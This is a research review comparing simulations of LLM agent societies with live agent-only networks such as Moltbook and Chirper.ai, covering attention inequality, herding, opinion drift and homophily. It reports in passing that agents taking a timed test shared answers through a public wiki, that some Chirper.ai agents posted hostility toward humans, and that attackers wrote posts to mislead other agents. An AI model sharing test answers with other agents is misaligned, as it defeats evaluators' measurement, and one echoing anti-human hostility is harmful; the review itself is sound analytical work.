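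Agents can also produce a heavy tail without preferring popular options. In June 2026, thousands of agents taking a timed test for OpenAI found they could edit a small public wiki and used it to pass each other answers. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studied how these agents decided which page to write on. In its model, an agent creates a new page 26 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the last 100 edits at random and writes on the same page as that edit.

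The model contains no preference for popular pages, yet 2.8 per cent of its pages attract at least 20 agents, compared with 3.1 per cent on the real wiki. Writing on a page puts it back at the top of the list of recent edits, where the next agent is likely to see it. Among equally visible pages, those with 50 previous writers were hardly more likely to be chosen than those with a few.

Garcia attributes Moltbook's regularities, including its inequality, to agents that follow majorities and connect preferentially to popular content, and cites the wiki study in support. But the wiki study found that agents copied what was in front of them, and it distinguished this from preferential attachment. To tell the two apart on Moltbook, researchers would need to know which posts were in each agent's feed when it chose where to comment.

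Even when agent networks closely match human data, the cause can differ. On Reddit and Twitter, discussions that are deep for their size tend to be narrow, and Garcia finds almost the same relation on Moltbook. On Moltbook, though, it arises because discussions hardly deepen as they grow. A discussion with ten times as many comments is about 13 times as wide but only 1.3 times as deep.

### Stronger tests

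A stronger test would use features that simple growth rules do not produce, or on which agents differ from people. *Local network growth* identifies two that the Barabási–Albert model fails to reproduce: clustering, the tendency of an agent's contacts to be in contact with each other, and the correlation between the link counts of connected agents. Hou and Ji found that Moltbook's network had more clustering and a more negative correlation than randomly rewired versions in which each agent kept the same number of incoming and outgoing links. De Marzo and colleagues could have measured both features in their simulated networks but reported only the distribution of links and how newcomers attached, though rerunning the simulation could still show whether it matches Moltbook on either one.

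Small recurring link patterns would also be a good test. In *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026) compared Moltbook up to 31 July with Reddit in 2008, during the first six months after its users could create their own communities. They counted how often each of the 13 ways that comments can connect three members occurred. The only pattern clearly more common on Moltbook was an agent commenting on two others, neither of whom responds. Reddit had more chains, more mutual exchanges and more cases of two people commenting on the same third person. That last pattern is expected when newcomers flock to a popular member, as they did in the 2023 simulation.

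A few very active accounts could produce much of this difference. An agent that comments on 1,000 others who never interact with each other creates 499,500 copies of the one-to-two pattern. Hou and Ji's rewired networks account for this by keeping busy accounts equally busy, and mutual exchanges were still rarer on the real Moltbook than in those networks. But their counts come from a random sample of 5,000 agents, which would contain only about 8 per cent of the links. They also found fewer closed triangles than expected, which is hard to reconcile with the high clustering they report for the whole network.

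This simulation's links had no direction, so it could not be tested against reciprocity on Moltbook, which was low by every measure. It could be tested on whether early arrivals stay ahead, as they should under preferential attachment and as they did when De Marzo and colleagues reshuffled the names. *Let There Be Claws* found that early accounts on Moltbook had collected more upvotes, but did not correct for their extra time on the site. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* found that the most influential agents were soon replaced, which fits poorly with preferential attachment, though many of them may have stopped posting.

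The relation between upvotes and comments would have been the best test. It differs from the one on Reddit, it has held up under Garcia's four checks, and it is not an obvious guess, since language models are so agreeable that one might have expected them to upvote everything they commented on. A 2023 simulation that let agents both vote and comment, and reported that votes lagged behind comments in large discussions, would have been strong evidence of foresight.

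The verdict on unequal attention is "anticipated". The researchers showed newcomers the link counts but never told the model to prefer popular members. The inequality disappeared when they hid both the counts and the lasting names. Moltbook's agents also see scores, so showing the counts was not unfair. The match is weak evidence for the simulation, because human platforms show the same inequality. The simulation did not model broadcasters, fading attention, one-way links or the upvote relation. Its most distinctive finding was that a model's bias towards certain names can determine who becomes popular, and none of these studies tested that on Moltbook.

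## Whether agents change one another's views and habits

Agents on Moltbook crowd into the same few discussions, but an agent could do that every day without changing what it writes. The simulation studies from 2023 and 2024 reported deeper effects, with agents following each other's votes, shifting their opinions and settling on common names. If agents on a live network influence each other in the same way, they should become more alike, or at least change from how they started.

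*Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes for a group's opinions. In consensus, everyone holds the same view; in polarization, there are two opposing camps; and in fragmentation, there are more than two.

### Votes and caution in *OASIS*

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied herding in *OASIS* by repeating an experiment that Muchnik and colleagues had run on people in 2013. They took 116,932 real Reddit comments and gave some one like, some one dislike and the rest no vote. Then 3,600 agents running on Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, read the comments and voted over 40 time steps. Comments that started with a like ended with scores close to those people had given. When a comment started with a dislike, people tended to offset it with likes, but agents added dislikes or gave fewer likes.

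The researchers also tried posts containing false statements, in groups of 100 to 10,000 agents. Among 100 agents, the first vote made no difference. Among 10,000, posts whose first vote was a dislike drew comments that disagreed more strongly with the false statement.

*OASIS* also reports "group polarization", which here means that like-minded members grow more extreme together, not that they split into camps. The researchers prompted 196 agents, modelled on popular X accounts, to start with conservative views. The agents then discussed whether a writer called Halen should risk attempting a great novel or keep producing ordinary ones. Every 10 steps, each agent gave its advice, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether that advice was more conservative than the agent's first answer. The advice grew steadily more conservative over 80 steps, and the shift was larger in a version of the model without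 its safety guardrails. But Yang and colleagues chose the starting view and compared later answers only with the first round. Agents might have become more cautious just by answering the same questions repeatedly, without reading each other.

The run with a million agents followed four true news stories and four false ones, and the agents wrote more posts resembling the false ones. It did not test herding or polarization. An ordinary agent had a 1 per cent chance of becoming active at each of the 60 steps, so about 55 per cent of ordinary agents (0.99⁶⁰) never did anything. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds that not every action in *OASIS* involves a call to a language model. The agents therefore had much less contact with each other than one would expect in a population of a million.

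### Opinions that drift towards agreement

In *S³*, Gao, Lan and colleagues (2023) tried to reproduce how attitudes spread among real people. For nuclear energy, they built a network from the accounts and follower links of 17,945 social media users and gave each user a positive or negative attitude. At each step, a language model received the user's profile, history, current attitude and new messages, and predicted the next attitude. Its predictions of attitude change were 83.9 per cent accurate. After Japan decided to release nuclear waste water into the sea, real support for nuclear energy fell sharply and then slowly recovered. Support among the simulated users did the same.

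*S³* was better tested against data than most simulations of its time, but influence between agents was built into its design. The software prompted agents for an updated attitude whenever messages arrived, and Moltbook has no such step.

In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (2023), Chuang, Goyal and colleagues had ten agents discuss claims known to be true or false, such as the claim that global warming is a conspiracy. The agents ran on a version of gpt-3.5-turbo, and each had a persona and an initial opinion between −2 (strongly disagree) and +2 (strongly agree). At each of 100 steps, one randomly chosen agent wrote a tweet, another read it and reacted, and a separate model converted the reaction into a score. When the claims were false, the spread of opinions (their standard deviation) fell from 1.49 to 0.60, and the average opinion ended at −1.33.

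A control experiment suggests that persuasion didn't cause the agents' shift towards the truth. The researchers asked each agent for its opinion ten times, about as often as an agent read a tweet in the main runs, but without showing it any tweets. The answers moved towards the truth in a similar way.

Another run is evidence against persuasion. In the DeGroot model, a standard account of social influence, each person's new opinion is a weighted average of their neighbours' opinions, and an average cannot fall outside the range of the numbers that go into it. Chuang and colleagues started all ten agents at +2 on the claim that global warming is a hoax, so averaging would have kept them at +2. Instead they ended at −1.3, which matches the language model's own leaning rather than the starting view of any character it was playing. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports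 similar movement in some model families, whose opinions drift towards an anchor outside the group's initial range.

The researchers had to use prompts to keep opinions apart. When they told agents to believe only information that supported their existing views, the final spread on false claims roughly doubled, to 1.24. All their topics had a correct answer, which may have made agreement easier. But *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026), which studies topics that people debate, cites evidence that models with alignment training tend toward consensus even without a persona.

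### Agreeing on a letter

In a naming game, players try to agree on an arbitrary name without anyone in charge. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran the game with 24 agents in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which appeared in *Science Advances* in 2025. In each interaction, the software paired two agents at random and had each pick one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw its last five interactions in its prompt, including its partners' choices and its own score, but was not told that it belonged to a group.

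The whole population settled on one letter within 15 rounds for three of the four models tested, and Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Agents also reached agreement in groups of up to 200 and with lists of up to 26 letters. In a game with only two letters, Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 kept their letter after 99.4 per cent of matches and switched after 97.3 per cent of mismatches. The population converged because any letter that got slightly ahead produced more matches and so gained more users.

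The group could also develop a preference that its members did not start with. On their first move, these agents chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, consistent with chance. By the third move they chose it 56.3 per cent of the time, because they reacted differently to equivalent histories of Q and M. Testing a single agent with no history would not have revealed this preference.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always played the other letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn an established convention ranged from 2 per cent to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. In one Llama 3.1 population, agents abandoned the weaker letter without any outside pressure. These are real effects of agents on one another, and unlike *S³*, the study was not meant to imitate people.

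### Testing for socialization on Moltbook

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Ming Li, Xirui Li and Tianyi Zhou define socialization as a change in an agent's observable behaviour resulting from sustained interaction in an AI-only society. The change must exceed both the drift the agent would have shown anyway and the effect of outside events. They looked for such change in 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments made up to 8 February 2026, after removing posts repeated word for word more than 1,000 times.

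Their vocabulary measures cover sequences of one to five words. A sequence is "born" on the day it first appears, "dies" on the day after its last appearance, and counts as active in between.

birth rate = sequences born today / sequences active today

death rate = sequences last seen yesterday / sequences active yesterday

Births of five-word sequences were very common at first, then fell to a steady level above zero, while deaths rose and then fluctuated. Li, Li and Zhou conclude that the agents' vocabulary keeps turning over instead of settling. But any growing collection of text would show some turnover, because most five-word sequences are rare. A sequence also counts as dead even if it would have returned on 9 February, after the data end. Without the same figures for a human forum, it is hard to say whether Moltbook's vocabulary was unusually unsettled.

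To study meaning, they averaged the numerical representations of each day's posts and calculated how similar the daily averages were. They also compared individual posts from one day with those from another.

The two measures can give very different results. Suppose three numbers describe how much a post is about code, religion and tokens. On Monday, three agents each write a post on a different subject, scored (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). On Tuesday, three new posts cover the same subjects. The average post is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) on both days, so the similarity between the averages is 1, the maximum. But of the nine pairs of a Monday post and a Tuesday post, three share a subject and score 1, while the other six score 0, so the average similarity across pairs is 0.33.

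Now suppose that by Wednesday every agent writes posts that mix the three subjects equally, and does so again on Thursday. The daily averages still point in the same direction and score 1, but now every pair of individual posts scores 1 too. The agents have converged completely, and only the comparison of individual posts shows it.

After the first few days on Moltbook, the similarity between the daily averages of posts stayed close to 1, while the similarity between individual posts stayed low. Posts became more similar to their ten nearest neighbours from the same day for only about three days. This early rise is to be expected when a site grows quickly, because a larger pool of posts contains closer matches.

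### Inertia, leaders and shared memory

A population can look stable while its members change in different directions, so Li, Li and Zhou also followed individual agents. For each agent with at least ten posts, they compared the average meaning of the earlier half of its posts with that of the later half:

drift = 1 − similarity(earlier half, later half)

Most agents drifted modestly and in no common direction, and they were as likely to move away from the site's overall average as towards it. The busiest agents drifted least, partly because an average of 50 posts varies less than an average of five.

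They then asked whether agents learn from votes. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups of, for example, ten, and picked out the top and bottom 30 per cent by score. If the agent learns, its next ten posts should move towards its successes and away from its failures:

net progress = change in distance from failures − change in distance from successes

If an agent's next posts are 0.1 further from its failures and 0.1 closer to its successes, its net progress is 0.1 − (−0.1) = 0.2. On Moltbook, net progress centred on zero. Shuffling the scores among an agent's posts, which removed any information the scores carried, gave almost the same distribution.

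In a similar test, the researchers checked whether agents' posts moved closer to the posts they commented on. They compared each such post with, for instance, the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on it and the 20 it wrote afterwards. The later posts were no closer to it than the earlier ones, and the results largely overlapped with those for random posts from the same day.

Both tests have good baselines, but they apply mainly to very busy accounts. The test of votes needs about 20 posts from an agent and the test of comments about 40, whereas the average author in the data had written seven or eight. Some of the busiest accounts were probably scripts, which could not have learned anything. Votes were also so unevenly distributed that many agents must have had ten posts with almost the same score. A single comment is only a small amount of "sustained interaction". An agent might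 also learn a useful tip or a new way of storing its notes from a thread and still write about the same subjects as before.

To look for lasting leaders, the researchers ranked agents each day with PageRank, a method from web search that gives an agent a high score if other high-scoring agents comment on it. They counted every agent above the widest gap in scores as a leader. This rule produces at least one leader every day, even on a site with no real leaders, so the number of leaders matters less than the fact that they changed over time. The top agents' share of the total score also fell sharply after the first few days.

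The test of shared memory was the weakest. The researchers posted 45 questions in the voice of a newcomer, asking for posts to read, accounts to follow or an introduction to the community. Only 15 received comments. Five of those drew references to accounts or posts, and only one drew valid references, which differed from one another. Li, Li and Zhou take this as evidence that the agents had no common memory of who or what mattered, but an unanswered question does not show that nobody knew the answer. In the week after 5 February, only about a third of all Moltbook posts received a comment, the same share as the researchers' questions.

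### Upvotes and templates in *MoltNet*

Feng and colleagues reached a very different conclusion about votes. In *MoltNet*, their month-long study, they report that agents respond strongly to social rewards and post more after receiving many upvotes. For each agent, they calculated the share of its posts that came after its most upvoted one. This share averaged about 60 per cent among agents with the most karma and about 35 per cent among those in the middle of the ranking.

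Chance explains much of this pattern. If an agent has written n posts and its best one is equally likely to be any of them, the expected share of posts that come after it is

(n − 1) / 2n

By chance alone, an average of 33 per cent of an agent's posts would come after its best one if it had written three, and 45 per cent if it had written ten. Agents with little karma had often written little, so they would have low shares even if votes had no effect. The share among agents with the most karma was 60 per cent, which is more than chance predicts, but their best posts may have come early because each post got more attention in Moltbook's first days. To show that upvotes encourage posting, the researchers would have to compare agents that were equally active before one of them wrote a popular post.

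They also compared agents' posts with their public profiles before and after each agent's most upvoted post. Average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256, and 71 per cent of the 9,214 agents moved away from their profile. The upvotes may not have caused this, since agents were drifting from their profiles over time anyway. Commands for the mbc-20 token also made up 57.2 per cent of all posts in the data, and an agent that began minting tokens after its most popular post would appear to have changed its identity because of the votes. The researchers do not mention excluding these commands, and they report no shuffled baseline for either test.

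| | Li, Li and Zhou | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Last day of data | 8 February | 28 February |
| Posts | 290,251 | 1,044,201 |
| Question about votes | Do an agent's next posts resemble its successes? | Does an agent post more, or leave its profile behind, after its greatest success? |
| Baseline | The same posts with shuffled scores | None reported |
| Answer | No | Yes |

The two answers are compatible. An agent can stray from its profile without imitating the posts that earned it votes, for example by promoting a token. The dates matter too, because Li, Li and Zhou's data end on 8 February, the day before the largest flood of token commands. Their null result is the stronger evidence on whether agents learn what to write from votes because it has a proper baseline, though it covers fewer days and mostly busy accounts.

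*MoltNet* also reports that communities developed their own formats for posts. Feng and colleagues grouped similar posts in each of 189 submolts and gave a language model the ten posts nearest the centre of each group. The model found a clear shared format in 406 of the 861 groups, across 130 submolts.

Shared formats are consistent with a diverse site, much as the three subjects in the toy example stayed distinct. They are weaker evidence that agents influence one another. Posts near the centre of a group are by definition among its most similar, and a single account repeating itself could produce a group whose posts all follow the same template. Feng and colleagues don't report how many accounts wrote the posts in each group, or whether newcomers changed their style to match. Some of the formats were the token commands themselves.

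The best evidence of influence in *MoltNet* comes from hostile threads. When the opening post was hostile towards another agent, 13.7 per cent of the comments were hostile too, compared with 3.6 per cent under other posts. After a hostile first comment, the share rose from 11.1 to 25.9 per cent. A contentious subject could provoke both the post and the comments, so contagion may not explain all of the increase. Still, agents plausibly respond in kind to the text in front of them, even if they have returned to their usual subjects by the next day. Most hostile comments received no reply.

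### Why a naming game converges and a forum does not

An agent in a naming game has to act on what others do. The software repeatedly gives it the same task with different partners, shows it each result and asks for a new choice. In Moltbook's first few days, the median agent had replied to only one other agent, and nothing obliged it to write again on the same subject. Whether its memory would have retained the exchange is disputed.

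The game's scoring also encourages agreement. An agent loses 50 points for a mismatch and can avoid the next loss by changing its letter. A Moltbook agent that writes about philosophy while its neighbour writes about software loses nothing, and may even get more attention by being different. The reward may not be essential, though, since Ashery and colleagues cite experiments in which small groups of models reached consensus without one.

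The small number of choices makes agreement easier to reach and to see. Two agents choosing at random from ten letters match one time in ten, but two agents writing freely will almost never produce the same post, and there is no obvious point at which they have "agreed". Each population in the game also consisted of copies of one model, which would have reacted similarly to similar histories, while Moltbook's agents run on many models.

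Some of the missing conditions were present in the case of the mbc-20 commands. Every command used the same machine-readable format, and one in a different format would presumably have earned nothing. Hundreds of thousands of posts followed that format within days. Li, Li and Zhou, who saw an earlier wave of token minting, also concluded that agents can coordinate quickly when actions are tied directly to incentives. But whoever designed the token chose the format, so the agents had no convention to negotiate, and some owners may have ordered their agents to use it.

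### Verdicts on influence

The simulations get different verdicts because they dealt with different kinds of influence.

For shared conventions, the verdict is "anticipated" where agents gain from matching one another and "not modelled" for ordinary conversation. The naming game showed that agents quickly settle on the same convention when they have a reason to, as they did with token commands. Its design makes it weak evidence about a forum where agents can write anything and gain nothing by matching.

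Agents on Moltbook did not converge in the subjects they wrote about, contrary to the idea that discussion draws agents together. What happened to their opinions is less clear, because two agents can write about the same subject and disagree. Chuang and colleagues' control experiment fits Moltbook better than their main result does. It suggested that much of what agents say comes from the underlying model rather than the conversation. Li, Li and Zhou explain the inertia they found in the same way.

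The spread of attitudes in *S³* and the fragmentation in Chuang and colleagues' simulation were built in. The *S³* software prompted agents to update their attitudes, and Chuang and colleagues prompted theirs to be stubborn. In *OASIS*, Yang and colleagues built in the cautious starting view but not its growth. Neither Moltbook study measured whether agents' views became more extreme, so we don't yet know whether the simulations were right about that.

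Herding is also hard to judge. Agents on live networks do tend to engage with what others have already engaged with, as *OASIS* would suggest, but so do people. *OASIS* more distinctively found that agents add further dislikes after a first one, which is hard to observe on Moltbook because only 0.31 per cent of votes there are downvotes. Someone could test it there by giving randomly chosen new posts a single downvote and comparing their scores a day later with those of other new posts.

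## Chirper.ai, the agent-only network of 2023

Chirper.ai opened in April 2023, the same month that Park and colleagues published their Smallville paper. Thousands of agents were following and answering each other in public on the site while other researchers were still building simulations. The site's operators later gave two research teams access to about a year of its records. The teams' analyses, both from 2026, let researchers compare Moltbook with an older live network.

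### How the agents worked

Chirper.ai resembles X. An owner describes an agent's identity, interests and personality in a short text called the backstory, and can then only watch. The platform runs the agent, with a standing prompt to act autonomously, pursue its own goals and treat the site as a social environment. On Moltbook, by contrast, an owner can rewrite the persona or instruct the agent at any time.

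Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, describe how an agent's next action is chosen. The software gives the model the agent's backstory and a record of its past posts and actions, then prompts the model to choose from a list of actions. The agent can write a post, reply, like or dislike something, follow or unfollow an account, search the web or the site, or look at trending posts and posts that mention it.

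Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, report that Chirper.ai offers an agent only a few options at a time, such as accounts to follow, usually drawn from recent activity. The agent's memory is a short summary of whether its earlier dealings with another agent were broadly positive or negative. A Moltbook agent that starts each visit in a fresh session has no such record unless it keeps one in its files.

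Both papers stress that the platform had no rules favouring particular behaviour. The menu may still have affected who followed whom. An agent that searches for posts about cats will mostly see accounts that write about cats, and it can follow only the accounts it sees.

It is unclear which models ran the agents. The site started with ChatGPT, moved to open models around July 2023, and used a large pool of variants. Fadaei and colleagues name Claude 3.7 in their appendix as the main model of the period they studied, but that must be a mistake, because their data end in April 2024 and Anthropic didn't release Claude 3.7 until February 2025.

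### The first studies

By July 2023 the site had more than 45,000 accounts, according to *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023), by Siyu Li, Jin Yang and Kui Zhao. They found that over 97 per cent of the content was non-toxic and that a few accounts produced most of the toxic posts.

That September, Jianwei Luo tested whether agents could recognise themselves and show empathy, in *Analyzing Character and Consciousness in AI-Generated Social Content* (2023). In one test, an agent received the message "I'm feeling nervous", and its reply had to meet five criteria, including validating the feeling and encouraging the sender to share more. The agent in Luo's example met four but failed because its reply was not personal enough. The test measures how an agent answers a researcher, so it shows very little about how agents treat each other.

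In 2024, He and colleagues studied the site's first 24 days and found homophily, the tendency to link with similar others. Agents interacted more with those that wrote in the same language or about similar things. Hashemi and Macy object that the study relied on likes, dislikes and comments. Agents react to posts on subjects they write about, so their reactions will show homophily even if they have no preference for similar accounts.

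### Gendered language and following

Fadaei and colleagues collected records of 74,889 agents and more than 140 million posts, including comments and reposts, from 1 May 2023 to 28 April 2024. They kept agents that wrote mainly in English and had posted at least 100 times, which left 20,080 agents and 1.56 million original posts. They combined each agent's posts from each week into one text, which GPT-4o mini scored from 0 (most masculine language) to 100 (most feminine).

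To check the scores, the researchers ran the same prompt on the tweets of 500 men and 500 women and got the right gender in 84 per cent of cases. The weekly texts from Chirper.ai contained only about five posts each, so their scores are probably less reliable. Many agents' scores swung back and forth from week to week. The researchers interpret this as fluid gender performance, but some of the variation may be noise from the short texts.

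The researchers measured homophily by calculating the correlation between the scores at the two ends of every follow link:

r = correlation(follower's score, followed agent's score)

The value of r would be 1 if agents followed only those with the same score, and about 0 if they followed at random. As baselines, the researchers randomly rewired each week's network 100 times in each of two ways, keeping the distribution of followers and followed accounts the same. In the real network, r was positive every week and well above both baselines, which stayed close to zero.

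Agents therefore followed others that wrote in a similarly gendered way, but gender may not have been the reason. The paper's example of masculine text, which scored 20, is about extreme sports and a business meeting. GPT-4o mini's explanations for its scores also mention subjects such as adventure and archaeology. Agents that followed each other because they shared a hobby would produce the same correlation. Owners could also specify an agent's gender when they created it, so some of the difference in language was there from the start.

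A correlation cannot show whether agents chose similar accounts (selection) or grew similar to those they followed (influence), so Fadaei and colleagues tested each separately. For selection, they modelled which new links appeared from one week to the next. In the first eight weeks, a difference of one standard deviation between two agents' scores lowered the odds of a new link by 17.5 per cent. The effect disappeared in weeks 9 to 16, and in weeks 17 to 32 new links were slightly more likely between dissimilar agents. Towards the end of the year, agents again preferred similar accounts.

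The paper suggests that similarity mattered less as the network grew. But weeks 9 to 16 ran from late June to late August 2023, around the time the platform changed its models, which may also have affected the agents' choices.

For influence, they modelled how much an agent's score changed from one week to the next:

change = φ × own score last week + γ × average score of followed agents last week + agent effect + week effect

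The agent effect removes lasting differences between agents, and the week effect removes changes that affect all of them at once. If γ is positive, agents move towards those they follow.

γ could also be positive if two agents influence each other or respond to the same event, so the researchers made a second estimate using agents two steps away. Suppose A follows B, and B follows C, but A does not follow C. If C's language predicts B's, and A then shifts in the same direction, the influence presumably reached A through B. This reasoning fails if A saw C's posts through search or among the trending posts, since both options were on the menu.

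| Weeks | γ, simple estimate | γ, using agents two steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0.03 | −0.07 (not significant) |
| 9–16 | −0.02 | −0.79 (not significant) |
| 17–24 | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.12 (not significant) |
| 25–32 | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.03 (not significant) |
| 33–40 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 41–48 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 49–52 | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.44 (not significant) |

Clear evidence of influence appears only from December 2023 to March 2024, and the effect was modest. Even at its largest, in weeks 41 to 48, it was less than a third as strong as an agent's tendency to return to its own usual score.

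Missing data add to the uncertainty. If every agent had posted every week, there would have been about 1.04 million weekly texts, but there were only 287,849. Some of the gaps fall in weeks before an agent existed. The researchers filled the gaps with scores from other weeks.

### Agents without a backstory

Hashemi and Macy studied 32,000 agents and 7 million English posts from April 2023 to May 2024. They represented each agent by the average meaning of its posts and found that agents in the same cluster of the follow network were 1.22 times as similar to each other as agents in different clusters.

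They also compared the accounts an agent followed with those it did not, month by month, and found the followed accounts 1.91 times as similar to it. They describe this as agents being 1.91 times more likely to follow similar accounts, but the figure is a ratio of similarities, not probabilities. They meant the figure to show that agents were already alike when they connected, but in the formula as written, only the list of followed accounts depends on the month, while an agent's average covers all its posts. If that average included later posts, the figure would include any similarity that developed after the agents connected.

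Of these agents, 4,805 had no backstory. They ran on the same platform as the others but without an owner's persona, which makes them the closest thing to an ablation on a live network. They still wrote mostly about familiar subjects, especially AI and technology, cats, food and music.

Hashemi and Macy also used these agents to look for signs that connected agents influenced each other. Similarity between connected agents rose about sixfold over a year, both among those with backstories and among those without. The rise among agents without backstories suggests that the cause was not just owners giving connected agents similar characters that took time to show. Agents with backstories also wrote posts that resembled those backstories less over time.

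Similar backstories therefore cannot be the whole explanation, but connected agents may also have become more alike without influencing each other, if all the agents on the site drifted towards one style. Hashemi and Macy's data make such a drift plausible, because a detector of AI-written text recognised the site's posts more easily over time. Hashemi and Macy report no comparison with unconnected pairs, which would have shown whether connected agents converged more than others. They acknowledge that their descriptive study cannot establish causes.

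Another of their tests used a language model to predict an agent's attitude to humans and its political leaning. For attitudes to humans, the F1 score (a combined measure of accuracy, out of 100) was 80.1 when the model had only the backstory written by the agent's owner, and 83.3 when it also had the posts and opinions of the agent's contacts. For political leaning, the score rose from 64.2 to 69.2. Most of what the model could predict therefore came from the backstory. The improvement from adding contacts could mean that agents influenced each other or that they chose like-minded contacts.

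The paper also reports much stronger political polarization than on human networks, with a score of 0.78 compared with 0.33 to 0.42. The score is based on how far the accounts linked to an agent lean to one side, and 1,678 of the 1,988 agents analyzed were liberal. If the scale runs from 0 for an even split to 1 when all the linked accounts are on one side, random links would give a score of about 0.69. By another measure, which adjusts for the size of each group, agents sorted themselves by politics much less than people do, scoring 0.13 compared with 0.58.

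### Hostility towards humans

About 31 per cent of the agents had written at least one toxic post, defined as one scoring above 0.5 on Google's Perspective tool. The average agent had written about 220 posts. If every agent had written that many, one toxic post in 600 would be enough to produce that share. Hashemi and Macy found the toxic posts spread over many moderately toxic agents, whereas the July 2023 study had found them concentrated in a few accounts.

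Humans were a common subject of toxic posts. The hashtag #KillAllHumans, which referred to a fictional "Human Extinction Celebration", appeared in May 2023, but only 91 agents used it, compared with 1,833 for #AIRights, which had appeared a month earlier. Other agents wrote that they were living in a simulation. These topics had less in common with the agents' backstories than any other topics did, so owners probably did not supply most of them directly.

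The researchers asked 500 agents whether they would repeat a toxic post they had written. Those first given a short reminder to consider how the post might affect others' emotions were 43 per cent less willing to do so. The researchers did not check what the agents posted afterwards.

### Comparison with Moltbook

Studies of the two networks cover five of the same patterns, though they seldom measured them in the same way.

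| Pattern | Chirper.ai, 2023–24 | Moltbook, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal attention | Followers close to a power law at first, but not later | Comments close to a power law at launch, but not later |
| Reciprocity | 42.8% of follow links | About 3 to 20% of comment links |
| Homophily | Agents follow others that write similarly | Agents rarely post in communities that match their profiles |
| Influence | Some signs after about eight months | None found in the first 12 days |
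| Harmful language | Under 3% of content in an early study | 3.1% of a filtered set of posts and comments |

Chirper.ai matched the simulations most closely in how unequally attention was distributed. In its first months, the distribution of followers was near the power law that the 2023 scale-free simulation had produced. The distribution later developed a broad peak in the middle and a sharp drop at the top. Garcia found a similar departure from the power law on Moltbook, in comments rather than followers. Chirper.ai also had unusually many agents with 10 to 25 links. Hashemi and Macy attribute this to the way agents choose whom to follow, but the short list of candidates they chose from might also have caused it.

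The reciprocity figures are not comparable, because one counts follows and the other counts comments. Hashemi and Macy report that Chirper.ai's rate was similar to that of human follow networks. The platform probably encouraged reciprocity, since its agents recorded whether they had got on with each other.

Homophily is also hard to compare because studies of Chirper.ai looked at links between agents, while studies of Moltbook looked at whether agents gather in suitable communities. Di Ciocco and colleagues found that Moltbook's communities were less distinct in content than Reddit's and that a community's identity predicted its posts less well over time. Moltbook's instruction files, which used the general community in every posting example, may explain some of this. Agents in the general community could still be commenting mostly on others like themselves. Applying Fadaei and colleagues'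 correlation to Moltbook's comments would show whether they are.

The results on influence from Moltbook and Chirper.ai conflict less than they seem to. The tests that found no socialization on Moltbook covered only its first 12 days, and Fadaei and colleagues, using their stricter estimate, found no influence in Chirper.ai's first 32 weeks either. If Moltbook followed the same timetable, influence would have become visible around September 2026. But Chirper.ai kept its agents running, whereas most of Moltbook's active agents became inactive within weeks, perhaps too soon to influence one another.

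The figures show no clear improvement in harmful language after three years of better models, although one would most expect progress here because developers train models to avoid abuse. However, the studies used different tools and definitions, and people wrote some of Moltbook's posts. Li argues that people were behind most of the hostility to humanity that made Moltbook famous. On Chirper.ai, a few agents produced posts hostile to humanity even though their owners could no longer give them orders, so agents don't always need a person to prompt them.

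Chirper.ai moved to Google's Gemini models after the period these studies cover. Repeating the measurements on its later records would show what changes when the models improve and the platform stays much the same, which could help separate the effects of models from those of platforms.

### Chirper.ai as a guide

Chirper.ai was a better guide than Smallville or *Project Sid* to Moltbook's unequal attention and its agents' talk about being AIs. Chirper.ai's agents were campaigning for AI rights within weeks, a year before the Infinite Backrooms, which the agents in the simulated towns could not have done because they played humans. Chirper.ai was little better than Smallville as a guide to lasting relationships. Its agents followed each other back, which might have led observers to expect closer ties than Moltbook's agents formed.

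There is no sign that anyone used Chirper.ai to predict Moltbook. De Marzo and colleagues cited sites like it as a reason for their simulation but did not test the simulation on Chirper.ai. The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void* mentions Chirper.ai only to compare sizes, and calls Moltbook several orders of magnitude bigger. But Moltbook's 2.9 million registered agents are only about 45 times the 65,000 the article gives for Chirper.ai. Chirper.ai also had more writing, with about six times as many posts and comments in a year as Garcia collected from Moltbook in eight months.

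Researchers had data from Chirper.ai that they could have used to forecast how agents would behave on Moltbook. Fadaei and colleagues collected their data in the summer of 2024, about 18 months before Moltbook opened, and Hashemi and Macy published an earlier paper on Chirper.ai in 2025. But Fadaei and colleagues were interested in gender stereotypes, and Hashemi and Macy were mainly interested in the harm such agents could do on social media used by people.

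## Owners, token promoters and attackers

Everyone who directed the agents in the simulated towns wanted the experiment to work. A user could give a Smallville resident an order, and Altera's researchers gave some villagers a religion or a tax policy to promote. On Moltbook, thousands of owners with their own interests could tell their agents what to post. Some of these owners had a token to sell, and others wrote posts meant to mislead other people's agents.

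### Reading human influence from the clock

Li tried to detect steering by owners from the timing of posts. An agent that posts only when its heartbeat wakes it should leave fairly even gaps between posts, and an owner who tells it to post immediately breaks the rhythm. Li measured how even the gaps were with the coefficient of variation (CoV):

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

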